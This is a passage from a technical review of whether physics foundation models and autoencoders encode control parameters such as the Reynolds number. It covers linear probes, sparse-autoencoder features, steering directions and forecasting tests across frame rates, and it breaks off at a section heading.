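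Such an imbalance appears in *Physics-Aware Representation Learning for Physical Systems*, where Ji, Shi and colleagues (2026) reran the JEPA on active matter with a linear probe and reported the parameters separately. The error was 0.059 for α but 0.460 for ζ, averaging 0.260. Qu and colleagues had reported 0.079 with their attentive probe. Differences between the two training runs may explain part of the gap, but it still suggests that much of what the attentive probe recovered does not lie along a straight line.

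Ji and colleagues traced the weakness to the original encoder merging its 16 snapshots into 4 early on, which loses temporal structure. When they replaced it with an encoder that keeps more of this structure, and resized the snapshots with a method that preserves their periodic patterns, the linear error for ζ fell to 0.197. This makes sense because a control parameter's influence often shows in how a field changes over time rather than in how it looks at any one moment.

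A probe's error also depends on whether the Reynolds number or its logarithm was standardised, which Qu and colleagues do not state. On the raw scale, the highest of the four Reynolds numbers in the shear-flow runs, 500,000, accounts for most of the variance. A probe that only detects whether a run has this value, and otherwise predicts the average of the other three, would have an error of about 0.03 on the raw scale, which looks excellent, but about 0.35 on the logarithmic scale. The difference could be larger still for the Rayleigh number, which spans a factor of 10,000.

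Qu and colleagues do not report a probe on an untrained network either. *WFAE* partly addresses this by reporting that trivial baselines explain almost none of the variation in the Reynolds and Schmidt numbers in shear flow. On another dataset from The Well, however, an encoder with random weights scored 0.91, so a good read-out there would be almost no evidence of learning.

The amount of labelled data affected the probes too. With a tenth of the shear-flow examples, the JEPA's error was 0.57, lower than VideoMAE's 0.67 with all of them. A probe that needs few examples suggests that the parameters are easy to find in the activations, but this result only compares two networks and doesn't test linearity.

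None of these results shows that different systems share a representation. Qu and colleagues trained a separate JEPA and a separate VideoMAE for each system, so the systems could not have shared one in those models. DISCO is a single network for many systems in The Well, so it would be better suited to testing this. One could train a probe for viscosity on shear flow and apply it to convection, where viscosity plays the same role in the momentum equation, but the study reports no such test.

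### Good forecasts without the Reynolds number

A network can forecast well without separating flows that have different Reynolds numbers. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, using flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. They trained a single-layer transformer on runs at Reynolds numbers from 125 to 725 and tested it on nine other values, including three just outside that range (100, 733 and 750).

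The network's input was five to seven successive readings of one velocity component at a single point, and it had to predict the next reading. One reading isn't enough to determine the phase of the cycle, because the velocity passes through the same value while rising and while falling, but several successive readings are. By Takens' theorem, 2d + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a system that needs d dimensions. Duthé and colleagues counted two dimensions for the cycle and one for the Reynolds number, which gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 readings. They also gave the network a three-dimensional latent space (the compressed code from which it makes its prediction).

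The network thus had enough capacity to represent the Reynolds number and roughly enough data to infer it, but it did not represent the number separately. The loops that different flows traced in the latent space overlapped strongly. The forecasts still worked, with a mean absolute error of at most about 0.023 for every test flow. They were best at intermediate Reynolds numbers and got worse towards both ends of the range.

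Duthé and colleagues then trained a second version with the Reynolds number as an additional input. Its loops separated and lined up in order of Reynolds number. Because the network was given the number, this ordering isn't evidence that it inferred the number from the flow, but the second version provides a baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost when the loops overlap. The researchers tried to reconstruct the whole velocity field from each version's latent coordinates. The average error was 0.00745 without the Reynolds number and 0.000112 with it, a factor of about 70. Without the number, the errors were concentrated in the wake, where vortex shedding is most sensitive to the Reynolds number.

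Duthé and colleagues' explanation is that training penalised only the error of the next prediction, and flows with similar Reynolds numbers change in similar ways over one step. The difference can be small. In The Well's shear flow, viscosity alone shrinks a ripple with a wavelength of 0.1 by about 4% in a tenth of a unit of time at a Reynolds number of 10,000, and by 0.08% at 500,000. It shrinks a ripple with a wavelength of 1 by less than 0.05% at either value. Misjudging the viscosity would therefore add a small error to the forecast of fine detail and almost none to that of large vortices. The error grows over longer forecasts, so training on many steps at once should make the Reynolds number more useful to represent.

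Duthé and colleagues note that the Reynolds numbers in this experiment were close together and that a deeper network might separate them. They judged the overlap from plots and reconstructions and did not train a probe for the Reynolds number, so the code may still contain a rough estimate. The result does not carry over directly to a physics foundation model, which takes entire fields as input. The latest snapshot is nearly enough to determine the state of the flow, so such a model can use the earlier ones to infer parameters.

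### Airfoil flows and the largest visible changes

Autoencoders are trained to compress a field into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuild it, without forecasting. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) tested whether the latents follow the parameters that define a flow or the resulting responses, such as lift and drag. They fitted each quantity with a weighted sum of the latents and computed R², the share of that quantity's variation that the fit explains.

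Their simplest case was an infinitely thin airfoil in air without viscosity, whose pressure distribution is fully determined by the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) and the camber (the curvature of the wing). An autoencoder with two latents, trained on 55 such distributions, organised them almost perfectly by these two parameters, with an R² of at least 0.9999 in each of four trainings, but its axes differed every time. The latent plane matches the plane of angle and camber to within about 0.3% if it can be stretched and sheared, but the mismatch is 16 to 35% if it can only be rotated or reflected. Straight lines were therefore reproducible but the angles between them were not, which is the freedom of coordinates discussed earlier.

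In the next case, a single latent had to describe the pressure around a thicker airfoil at 91 angles of attack. The latent varied with the angle along the same curve as the lowest pressure in the flow. Tognaccini and colleagues see this as evidence that the network encoded a response (the lowest pressure) rather than a parameter (the angle). Since only the angle varied, either quantity determines the other, so the only evidence for this interpretation is the shape of the curve. Principal component analysis, a linear method that finds the direction of greatest variation, gave the same curve. Strong suction near the front of the wing causes most of the differences between these pressure fields, so any method designed to preserve those differences will follow the suction.

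The contrast between parameters and responses is more interesting in the third case, which includes viscosity, turbulence and stall. Tognaccini and colleagues simulated four symmetric airfoils, with thicknesses of 4 to 10% of their length, at angles from 0 to 30 degrees. All 124 flows had a Reynolds number of 5 million. The table gives the range of R² over four training runs with two latents.

| Quantity | Kind | R² |
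|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | parameter | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| Drag | response | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Lift | response | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Thickness | parameter | 0.13 to 0.29 |

The latents followed drag far better than thickness, although thickness was one of the two parameters used to generate the data. The other parameter, the angle of attack, had the highest R² in every training, so the latents did not always follow responses better than parameters. Drag rises steeply with the angle, and Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that this relation may explain part of drag's R². They also point out that thickness changes the flow comparatively little. An autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error most by encoding the largest differences between fields, and in these data the angle causes them.

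The latents may still encode thickness despite its low R², since the fit was linear. In the latent plane, each airfoil forms its own curve, with the stall in the right place for its thickness. A nonlinear probe might well recover the thickness from these curves.

### A latent that scales with the Reynolds number

Tognaccini and colleagues then used a database of 272 flows in which the Reynolds number varies. It covers four airfoils at 17 angles, with Reynolds numbers of 100,000, 1 million, 5 million and infinity, meaning air without viscosity. This time they trained the autoencoder in two stages. They first trained it with two latents on only the flows without viscosity. They then added a third latent, V₃, and trained it on all the flows, with a penalty that kept the first two latents at their first-stage values.

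At zero angle of attack, the third latent follows a power law:

|V₃| = 8.04 × Re^(−0.2545)

The fit has an R² of 0.997. It gives a V₃ of about 0.43 at a Reynolds number of 100,000, 0.24 at 1 million and 0.16 at 5 million. This is the closest any of the four studies comes to an explicit formula linking a learned coordinate to a dimensionless number.

However, the staging explains much of this result. For any airfoil and angle, the flow without viscosity already fixed the first two latents, so only V₃ could represent the effects of viscosity. The researchers had also set V₃ to zero for flows without viscosity, which showed the network which flows had an infinite Reynolds number, although it never received the finite values. For V₃ to vary smoothly, its size had to shrink towards zero as the Reynolds number rose.

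The exponent is less meaningful than the fit suggests. An autoencoder with V₃² as its third latent could store the same information, since the decoder could take the square root, but the exponent would then be −0.51. Tognaccini and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent may not be unique, because training sets the scale of the latent. They regard the robust finding as being that |V₃| falls steadily as the Reynolds number rises, which holds for all four airfoils. The fit also uses only three finite Reynolds numbers, and many smooth curves look like a power law when sampled at only three points.

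Away from zero angle, V₃ also grows with the angle of attack and varies with the thickness of the airfoil, as drag does, so it doesn't track the Reynolds number alone. At zero angle, drag is proportional to about |V₃|^0.6, with an R² of 0.989, and the fit is slightly better for friction drag. V₃ therefore measures a response, namely how much viscosity alters the flow, and it lines up with the control parameter, the Reynolds number, when everything else stays the same.

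### Enstrophy as a yardstick for Walrus

Only one of the four studies looked inside Walrus. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained their sparse autoencoder on the activations in block 20, halfway through the network, using 112 shear-flow runs. To rank its 22,528 features, they used enstrophy, the squared vorticity ω added up over the whole domain:

E = ∫ ω² dx

Enstrophy is a good choice for finding features related to vortices. It is a state quantity, but it is connected to the Reynolds number through its rate of change. In a two-dimensional flow without forcing or walls, such as this one, the equations give

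dE/dt = −2ν ∫ |∇ω|² dx

Enstrophy therefore falls faster when the viscosity ν is high or when the vorticity varies sharply from place to place. A network that represented both the rate of decline and how sharply the vorticity varies would have enough information to calculate the viscosity.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald summed each feature's activation over all patches at each time step of a reference run (Reynolds number 10,000, Schmidt number 0.2). They computed the rank correlation between this sum and enstrophy, where a value of 1 means that both quantities put the time steps in the same order. The best feature reached 0.85. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times, and 99% of the resulting correlations were below 0.30. About a tenth of all features exceeded 0.30 (one figure caption gives 6%). Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy does not single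 out particular features very well.

This may be because the right-hand side of the equation for dE/dt is never positive, so enstrophy can only fall during a run. Ranking the time steps by enstrophy is then nearly the same as ranking them by time, and any feature that fades steadily will correlate strongly with enstrophy. The tracer's contrast also falls steadily as it mixes, so a feature that responded only to the tracer could score just as well. The threshold of 0.30 is too easy to pass because shuffling the time steps destroys such trends. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also ranked the features by their correlation with the rate of change of enstrophy, which need not follow a steady trend. The highest correlation was 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

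Where a feature activates is more informative than how much it activates in total. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared activation maps from three runs. Each run's Péclet number follows from its other two dimensionless numbers.

| Run | Reynolds number | Schmidt number | Péclet number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 56 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Early on, at step 15, runs 50 and 56 looked very similar. In both runs, one feature was active in the layers with a high tracer value and another in the layers with a low value. All ten features that correlated best with enstrophy across the whole dataset also looked similar in the two runs. Run 3 showed little activation in these features.

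Neither the Reynolds number nor the Schmidt number can explain this grouping. Runs 50 and 56 differ in both, while run 3 shares its Reynolds number with run 50 and its Schmidt number with run 56. At step 15 the flows still resemble their starting states, so the shared features may come from layers of similar width and position. Three runs are too few to settle this, but the features more likely reflect visible structure than a similarity parameter.

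By the later snapshots, however, features that had marked the same layers in both runs no longer had consistent roles, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one snapshot to the next. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald consider two explanations. Walrus may smooth the flow too much, leaving less structure to represent, or it may spread the same structure over many weakly active features. Accumulated smoothing seems unlikely in this experiment, because every input came from the numerical simulation and Walrus predicted only one step at a time. The flow itself becomes more complicated as vortices form and merge, which could be enough to spread its description over more features.

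MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied a similar method to the weather model GraphCast, with clearer results. They found one feature that tracks the extent of Arctic sea ice and another for the Antarctic, although sea ice is not among the model's inputs. Here too, a feature could match only because both it and the ice follow the seasons, and features from a GraphCast with random weights also had daily and yearly cycles. The evidence is stronger for tropical cyclones, because the researchers could check each feature against the recorded positions of storms. One feature reached an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no missed storms and no false alarms, while the best single activation in the network reached 0.01. Position labels like these would be a better test of vortex features in Walrus than a total that only decreases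 over time.

### When a control parameter appears and when a state quantity does

A network can learn to represent a control parameter only if that parameter varies in the training data. GraphCast learned from the weather of one planet, and Tognaccini and colleagues' 124 stalling airfoils all had the same Reynolds number, so the parameters that stayed constant could not appear in the learned representations. Among the parameters that do vary, a network seems to represent those that its output depends on.

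DISCO's large network outputs a rule of motion that stays fixed throughout a run while the state changes. The network therefore needs to represent only the rule's coefficients, and its 384-number bottleneck discourages it from storing much else. An autoencoder instead reconstructs the field it was given. A parameter affects its reconstruction only through visible changes in the field, so the latents capture the largest changes first, whether people would call them parameters or responses. The Reynolds number got its own latent only after staged training had assigned every other large change to the first two latents.

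A one-step forecaster such as Walrus falls between these cases. It needs a detailed description of the current state, but it needs the rule only to the extent that differences in the rule affect the next snapshot. It should therefore have many features for layers, interfaces and vortices, and represent the viscosity more weakly. Duthé and colleagues' overlapping loops and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's features for tracer layers both fit this expectation.

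The Walrus study could hardly have found a Reynolds feature, though, even if one existed, because Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked features by how they varied over time, and the Reynolds number is constant within a run. A feature that represented it perfectly would have had the same activation at every time step and no correlation with enstrophy. Finding one would require comparing a feature's average activation across runs with different Reynolds numbers but the same starting state. The Well's shear-flow runs allow this comparison because they repeat each starting state at every Reynolds number.

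Anything such a search found would still need to be tested for invariance. None of the four studies made rescaled copies of a flow, so their read-outs could be tracking either viscosity in the dataset's units or a dimensionless number. The dependence on the task also complicates comparisons between networks. If a probe finds the Reynolds number in DISCO but not in a forecaster, the forecaster may still obey the same physics.

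## Whether a readable quantity can also be controlled

A probe that recovers the Reynolds number from a network's activations shows only that the activations contain that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' inner workings, points out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. A forecasting network might compute the viscosity in its early layers, use it there to estimate how fast ripples fade, then carry it along unused. A probe on a late layer would find the viscosity, but changing it there would not affect the forecast.

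### How a probe can point the wrong way

Even when a network uses a quantity, the probe's direction may differ from the one the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces this partly to chance. In a finite sample, nearly every direction in activation space correlates slightly with the target, including directions that have no effect on the output. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe, can give these directions large weights.

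Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1. The network uses a direction that also has a standard deviation of 1 and follows the target almost perfectly, so the probe gives it a weight of about 1. An unused direction has a standard deviation of only 0.001 and a chance correlation of 0.01 with the target, so its weight is 0.01/0.001, or 10. This changes a typical reading by only about 0.01, so the probe remains accurate. But steering along the probe's weights moves the activations ten times as far along the unused direction as along the one the network uses.

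Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, can correct this. With a penalty of 0.01 added to each variance, the weights in the example become 0.99 and 0.001. In the experiments in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ridge probes mostly found directions that worked when the researchers chose the penalty by testing interventions. Least-squares probes on a toy transformer pointed the wrong way even with all possible data, so chance is not the whole explanation.

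Language models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many features weighted heavily in a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers were good indicators of the model's behaviour but had little influence on it. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, therefore grades claims about what a network represents. The weakest grade requires only that a probe work on data like its training data, while a much stronger one requires that editing the signal steer the model.

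### Three studies of a simulated fluid

In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (November 2026), Manvendra Modgil measured the gap between reading a quantity and controlling it in small networks that encode two-dimensional flows on a 64 × 64 grid. Nothing stirs these flows, so they gradually die down. Before each of the three studies, Modgil fixed the hypotheses, pass marks and code, and he opened the test data only once.

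The first study tested a JEPA, a type of network that Qu and colleagues also used. The table compares it with the same network before training and with a network that learned only to give similar encodings to shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of a single snapshot. Each value is the R² of a linear probe.

| Quantity | JEPA | Untrained | Single snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enstrophy (log) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
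| Palinstrophy (log) | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Vortex count (log) | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Share of area dominated by rotation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Dissipation (log) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Viscosity (log) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The JEPA beat the untrained network by the required margin on enstrophy, vortex count and palinstrophy, which measures how sharply the vorticity varies from place to place. But the rules also required a clear gain on the share of area dominated by rotation, and the JEPA did not show one, so the hypothesis that it organises its encoding around fluid quantities failed. Learning real fluid dynamics also added little, since a JEPA trained on invented, non-physical dynamics did slightly better on the same three quantities.

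Viscosity is the only control parameter in the table, and the JEPA did no better on it than the untrained network. A network that learned to predict the velocity field itself reached 0.71. Qu and colleagues found the opposite order for shear flow, where their JEPA recovered the parameters better than a field forecaster did. The two studies used different flows, networks and probes, so the training objective alone probably does not determine how readable a control parameter is.

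The second study tested whether enstrophy stands out enough in an encoding to be found without labels. Modgil used flows without viscosity, in which enstrophy stays constant, and looked for directions that vary little within a run but a lot between runs. In autoencoders that reconstruct the velocity, the best such direction correlated with enstrophy at 0.86, compared with 0.38 in an untrained network. A regulariser that spreads information evenly over the encoding lowered this correlation to 0.52, yet a probe's R² for enstrophy rose from 0.86 to 0.93. In autoencoders that reconstruct the vorticity, prominence also fell, but by less than the test required. The regulariser also made reconstruction about 25 times worse, which may explain part of both drops in prominence.

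A prominent direction can still have little effect when used for steering. In an exploratory test, Modgil pushed three field-predicting networks two standard deviations along their enstrophy directions. The enstrophy of the output changed by 1 to 5%, and in two of the networks this was within the range produced by random directions.

### What it takes to make a dial

For the third study, Modgil described each flow by two numbers, where E is its energy and Z its enstrophy:

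loudness = log E

shape = log(Z/E)

Doubling every velocity raises the loudness by log 4 and leaves the shape unchanged. The shape number is higher when more of the energy is in fine structures. A direction counted as a dial only if it met all of these conditions on two separate test sets:

- A push of one standard deviation changes loudness and shape by at least 0.2 in total, and larger pushes have larger effects.
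- Shape accounts for at least 70% of the change for a shape dial, and at most 20% for a loudness dial.
- Encoding the altered flow again recovers the push, and no more than half of the change is one pattern common to all flows.
- The altered flow has a realistic balance of coarse and fine structure, with almost no grid artefacts.

The full vortex direction in Walrus seemed to add a fixed pattern to the flow, so the limit on a common pattern would be a useful check on it.

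Modgil first tried the four main axes of variation in each of 21 existing networks. None of these 84 directions had a total effect as large as 0.1, which is a change of roughly 10%. Pushing along a probe's direction for shape also barely changed the output, although the probe's readings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the true shape.

Making the quantities controllable required a different design. Modgil split the encoder into a branch that produced a short code of eight numbers and a main branch for the rest of the flow. The main branch received each flow scaled to the same overall strength, so information about strength could reach the decoder only through the short code. Random distortions also made the main branch's information about shape less reliable. A probe could still read shape from that branch's input with an R² of 0.61, down from 0.97, but the decoder now got its information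 about shape mainly from the short code. Modgil interprets this to mean that a decoder relies on whichever branch is more reliable.

On the final test data, all eight trained networks had a loudness dial. Shape dials worked in three of the five networks trained with the distortions, one short of the pass mark of four, and in none of the six control networks. In the two networks trained with the distortions that failed, one shape direction was weak and produced too many artefacts, and the other narrowly missed the realism condition on one test set. With five networks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 15 to 95%.

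Neither loudness nor shape is dimensionless, but together with viscosity they give a Reynolds number. Taking √E as the speed and √(E/Z) as the length gives, up to a constant,

log Re = ½ loudness − ½ shape − log ν

At a fixed viscosity, raising the loudness by 1 would multiply this Reynolds number by about 1.65, and raising the shape by 1 would divide it by the same factor, so raising both equally would leave it unchanged. But these networks only reconstruct the current flow and do not forecast, so their dials change a state quantity. The control test for a Reynolds direction is whether changing it alters how the flow evolves afterwards as expected.

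### Choosing directions by their effect

Modgil found the direction that controls loudness by looking for the one where a push came closest to multiplying the whole field by a constant. The main axes of variation did not work because loud flows in the data also tend to be coarse, so these axes mix the two properties. Pushing along a direction made perpendicular to loudness within the code still changed loudness about as much as shape.

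A study of particle collisions used the same principle with more precise results. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, steered a network that generates collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. The Z boson, a short-lived particle, can decay into two muons, and the combined mass of muon pairs therefore has a peak near 91 GeV. Directions from a difference of average activations and from a linear probe changed the masses in ways that made no physical sense. The researchers then calculated how small changes in the activations would affect the mass, and chose a direction that strongly shifts pairs near the Z peak but hardly affects the others. With steering strengths α from −3 to 3, the fitted mass moved from 62 to 131 GeV and stayed within 5% of

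M(α) = M(0) × exp(0.122α)

Each unit of α multiplies the mass by 1.13. A Reynolds direction would have to produce the same kind of response to pass the control test. A random vector of the same length left the mass between 89 and 92 GeV.

Because the researchers chose this direction for its effect on the mass, its success is weak evidence of how the network normally produces the Z peak. Removing the direction is a better test, and it broadened the peak by about 18%, compared with 1 to 4% for random directions. The network therefore does use the direction, but the peak remained without it. The direction also changed over the 200 steps in which the network generated each collision, and the researchers needed a separate vector for every step.

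### What normalisation hides

Modgil avoided per-sample normalisation, a common step that rescales each input, or its activations, by its own mean and spread. In pilot runs with this step, the R² of a probe for the logarithm of energy fell to between 0.01 and 0.02. The pilots are recorded only as a summary in the project's log, but the result makes sense because the step makes a flow identical to a copy of it twice as fast, so no later layer can distinguish them.

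The same loss affects any network that rescales each input by its own size, unless the network also receives the scale factor. If a probe for energy, enstrophy or speed fails in such a network, the cause may be the preprocessing rather than a failure to learn.

If a designer divides all the snapshots in a sequence by one common factor, the changes between them still contain enough information to estimate the Reynolds number. Dividing each snapshot by its own factor removes more information, because it also hides the overall decline of the flow. Even then, if a flow contains ripples with wavelengths of 0.1 and 1 at a Reynolds number of 10,000, in the units of The Well's shear flow, the short ripple shrinks by about a third relative to the long one in one unit of time. But a flow with only one wavelength would not appear to fade at all.

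Where the network normalises also matters. In an early version of Modgil's design, the two branches shared their first layers, and a probe could still read loudness from the normalised content with an R² of 0.99. The shared layers had probably turned differences in strength into differences in pattern, which rescaling cannot remove. To interpret a probe for speed in Walrus, one would therefore need to know both whether and where the network normalises.

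### When one direction is too few

Some quantities may need many directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that encode video, using clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions. From about a third of the way through the network, linear probes could reliably read the direction of motion. To find out how widely the network spreads this information, the researchers trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it reads, and trained another probe on the rest, repeating this until the probes stopped working. They estimated that the direction of motion takes up roughly 40 to 50 features at that depth.

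They then altered the activations so that a chosen number of these probes would all read 90 degrees, and measured the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Its readings differed from 90 degrees by an average of 83 degrees before the change, more than 50 degrees when they used one to five probes, and about 12 degrees when they used 20. Each probe covers two dimensions, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine, so 20 probes alter 40 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions.

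Redundancy would explain this. Suppose the activations contain 20 equally strong copies of the direction of motion, and a probe averages them. Turning five copies from 0 to 90 degrees moves the probe's reading to only about 18 degrees, because the other 15 still point to 0. But the network's later layers might read only a few of the copies. Joseph and colleagues scored their steering with a probe, not by its effect on a prediction, so the need for 20 probes may come partly from the scoring probe.

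When a quantity rises along a line, one concept direction can be enough to control it, even if redundant copies of it occupy 40 dimensions. Adding the difference between two group averages shifts every copy at once, whereas a probe's direction may include only some of them. This could be one reason why differences of averages had visible effects in Walrus. The vortex experiments were also easier, since they only required adding or removing a feature, while the video experiment required reaching a particular angle. Joseph and colleagues take the contrast with Walrus as a sign that compact physical variables depend on what a network learns from and what it learns to do, but the different tasks and scoring could account for some of the contrast.

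Angles are also hard to control by adding a fixed vector. A vector that points towards 90 degrees helps if the ball is moving at 45 degrees, but if the ball is moving at 270 degrees, the same vector first cancels the signal and then reverses it. Controlling the angle requires a rotation, and the amount depends on the current angle. The same problem arises with the repeating vortices behind a cylinder, which Hu and colleagues tried to bring back into step. Adding a fixed vector to a pair of oscillating features moves the cycle forward at one moment and backward half a cycle later. Rotating such pairs reduced the forecast error by 26% with sparse autoencoder features, by 16% with principal components and by only 4% with the raw activations.

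The logarithm of the Reynolds number doesn't wrap around like an angle, so a network could represent it along a straight line. The network could instead use many features that each respond to a limited range of values. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 would then take a different vector from going from 100,000 to 500,000, even though both steps are the same size in the logarithm. A direction computed from either pair would describe the network's representation only over that range.

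### Separate terms of an equation

A network might also represent the effects that a dimensionless number compares. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) looked for such effects in physics-informed neural networks. Such a network takes a position and a time and returns the solution of one equation at that point. Training penalizes it for violating the equation or its starting and boundary conditions. The researchers trained 36 networks, three for each of 12 problems. They calculated each term of the equations from independent solutions and then tried to read that term from the activations.

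In Burgers' equation, ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x², the advection term is u ∂u/∂x and the diffusion term is ν ∂²u/∂x². The table gives R² for three problems set aside for a pre-registered test. For comparison, it also gives the 95th percentile of the scores of networks that were untrained or trained on other equations. The last column is for a simple polynomial in position, time and the network's output.

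| Problem | Term | Last hidden layer | Comparison networks | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | advection | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Burgers | diffusion | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | advection | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Modified Burgers | diffusion | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | advection | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Advection–diffusion | diffusion | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

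The diffusion terms are the better evidence because the output explains much less of them. But there is no comparison with a network trained to reproduce the same solution without the equation. That network would also need activations that change sharply where the solution does, and a probe might assemble the diffusion term from those as well.

Dimensionless numbers are built from these terms. In the advection–diffusion problem, the flow speed is 0.5, the diffusivity D is 0.002 and the domain is 2 units long, which gives a Péclet number of 500. But each network was trained with only one value of D. Multiplying a probe's target by a constant changes the probe's weights but not its R², so a probe for D ∂²u/∂x² has the same R² as one for the curvature ∂²u/∂x². The experiment therefore cannot show whether a network represents D, let alone the Péclet number.

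Stronger evidence would come from a single network trained on many diffusivities, if its activations contained the advection and diffusion terms in the right proportion. To change the Péclet number in such a network, a researcher would have to scale the part of the activations that represents diffusion, because halving the diffusivity halves the diffusion term everywhere, whatever its sign. Adding the same vector everywhere would instead shift the term by a constant.

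Patil and colleagues tested control by removing single features that a sparse autoencoder had found. When they removed a feature that matched a physical quantity from the second-to-last hidden layer, about 49% of the change in the solution fell within the fifth of the domain where that quantity was greatest, compared with 26% for other features with a similar overall effect. Removing matched features also made some networks violate their equations more than removing the others did, by a factor of about 2 for the heat equation and 3.5 for the Schrödinger equation. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, the opposite happened.

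The effects were therefore specific to a place but not to a term. When the researchers removed a feature that matched one term, that term changed most in only about half the cases, no more often than with the control features. They expected this, since every term depends on the solution and changes with it. The diffusion direction in Walrus had a similar weakness, because it altered the velocity and pressure as well as the tracer.

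## Forecasting when scales, parameters and regimes change

A network's forecasts for dynamically similar flows have to agree after rescaling, whether or not the network has a direction for the Reynolds number. One can check this without looking at any activations. If a forecaster works in similarity parameters, its accuracy should hardly change when the same physics appears at another scale, and should drop mainly when a dimensionless number such as the Reynolds number leaves the range of the training data.

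Any network passes this test if the experimenter rescales the grid spacing and the frame interval along with the flow and divides all velocities by a typical speed, because the arrays of numbers stay the same. A useful test has to change the sampling or the physics.

### The same physics at another frame rate

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasting when the time between frames changes. Its benchmark, PhysBiasBench, covers eight equations, including the Gray–Scott equations, Burgers' equation, a wave equation and two kinds of two-dimensional turbulence. Each simulation has about 100 stored frames. The networks received five frames and forecast the next ten. In training, these frames were two, three or four stored frames apart, and the tests added spacings of one and five.

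The benchmark also varies the complexity of the starting field, for example by using one to five blobs. Training covered the three middle levels of complexity, and always paired the simplest of these with the shortest training stride and the most complex with the longest. Chu and colleagues trained five architectures on three mixtures of data, with four versions of each architecture: one trained from scratch and three pretrained models of different sizes. With 25 combinations of stride and starting field and five forecast lengths, this gives 60,000 error measurements.

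Changing the stride alters only grid-based ratios such as UΔt/Δx, not the equation, its coefficients or the solution. Doubling every speed, diffusivity and reaction rate gives a dynamically similar system that runs twice as fast. Its frames match every second frame of the slower system, except that the velocity values are doubled. A network that fails at a new stride would therefore probably also fail on the faster system, unless someone adjusted the frame interval.

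The table gives the results for the balanced training mixture. An error of 0.225 is 22.5% as large as the true field. For the last column, Chu and colleagues divided each network's error by its error on the training combinations and averaged the ratios.

| Difference from training | Average error | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.225 | 1.00 |
| familiar strides and starting fields in new pairings | 0.282 | 2.57 |
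| starting field out of range | 0.287 | 2.55 |
| stride out of range | 0.428 | 4.75 |
| both out of range | 0.419 | 4.75 |

New strides increased the error most. For out-of-range strides, the median ratio of error to the training reference was 1.9, and the average error also rose by a factor of 1.9. The error reached roughly seven to eight times the reference in the hardest combinations, but these ratios overstate the typical increase. Some networks had errors of about 1% on the easiest equation, so even a modest error elsewhere on the grid gives a large ratio.

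The wave equation is the most informative case because it has no control parameter. The wave speed drops out of the equation if one measures lengths in box widths and times in the time a wave takes to cross the box. A forecaster that worked in similarity parameters would only have to extrapolate in the time between frames. In the benchmark's units, a wave travels 0.64 grid cells between stored frames, so training covered 1.28 to 2.56 cells per step and the tests added 0.64 and 3.2. At both new strides, the error was about nine times the training reference for most starting fields.

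A stride of five makes the task itself harder because ten steps then cover 50 stored frames. This can't explain poor forecasts at a stride of one, where ten steps cover only ten stored frames and the field changes less at each step. The five input frames also show how far the waves move per step, so the networks had the information they needed. The speed direction in Walrus, which came from two sampling rates, suggests that a forecaster can represent the frame rate internally. PhysBiasBench did not include Walrus, but its results show that other networks adapt poorly to a rate outside their training range.

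The other axis of the benchmark changes some dimensionless numbers, although Chu and colleagues describe it as a change of complexity. In Burgers' equation, with a speed of 0.5 and a viscosity of 0.01, a Reynolds number based on the shortest wavelength in the starting field falls from about 150 at the simplest level to about 30 at the most complicated. In Kolmogorov flow, where a wavy force keeps stirring the fluid, the axis changes a real control parameter, the wavelength of the force, from a half to a sixth of the box. Going out of range on this axis gave a median ratio of only 1.3 over all equations, and in Kolmogorov flow many test combinations stayed near the training reference. Kolmogorov flow was already one of the hardest equations in training, which leaves less room for the ratio to grow. Still, these results are nearly the reverse of what one would expect from networks that work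 in similarity parameters.

Pretraining on other physics did not reliably help either. Chu and colleagues trained two versions of each architecture on the benchmark, both the same size, one pretrained and one starting from scratch. The pretrained version did worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and equation, and on average pretraining raised the error by 2.3%. For the Poseidon architecture, pretraining cut the error on decaying turbulence by 38% but tripled it on the Fisher–KPP equation for a spreading population. If these networks had learned from pretraining how advection or diffusion works in general, pretraining would probably not have raised the error so much on such a simple equation.

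### Rescaled examples as training data

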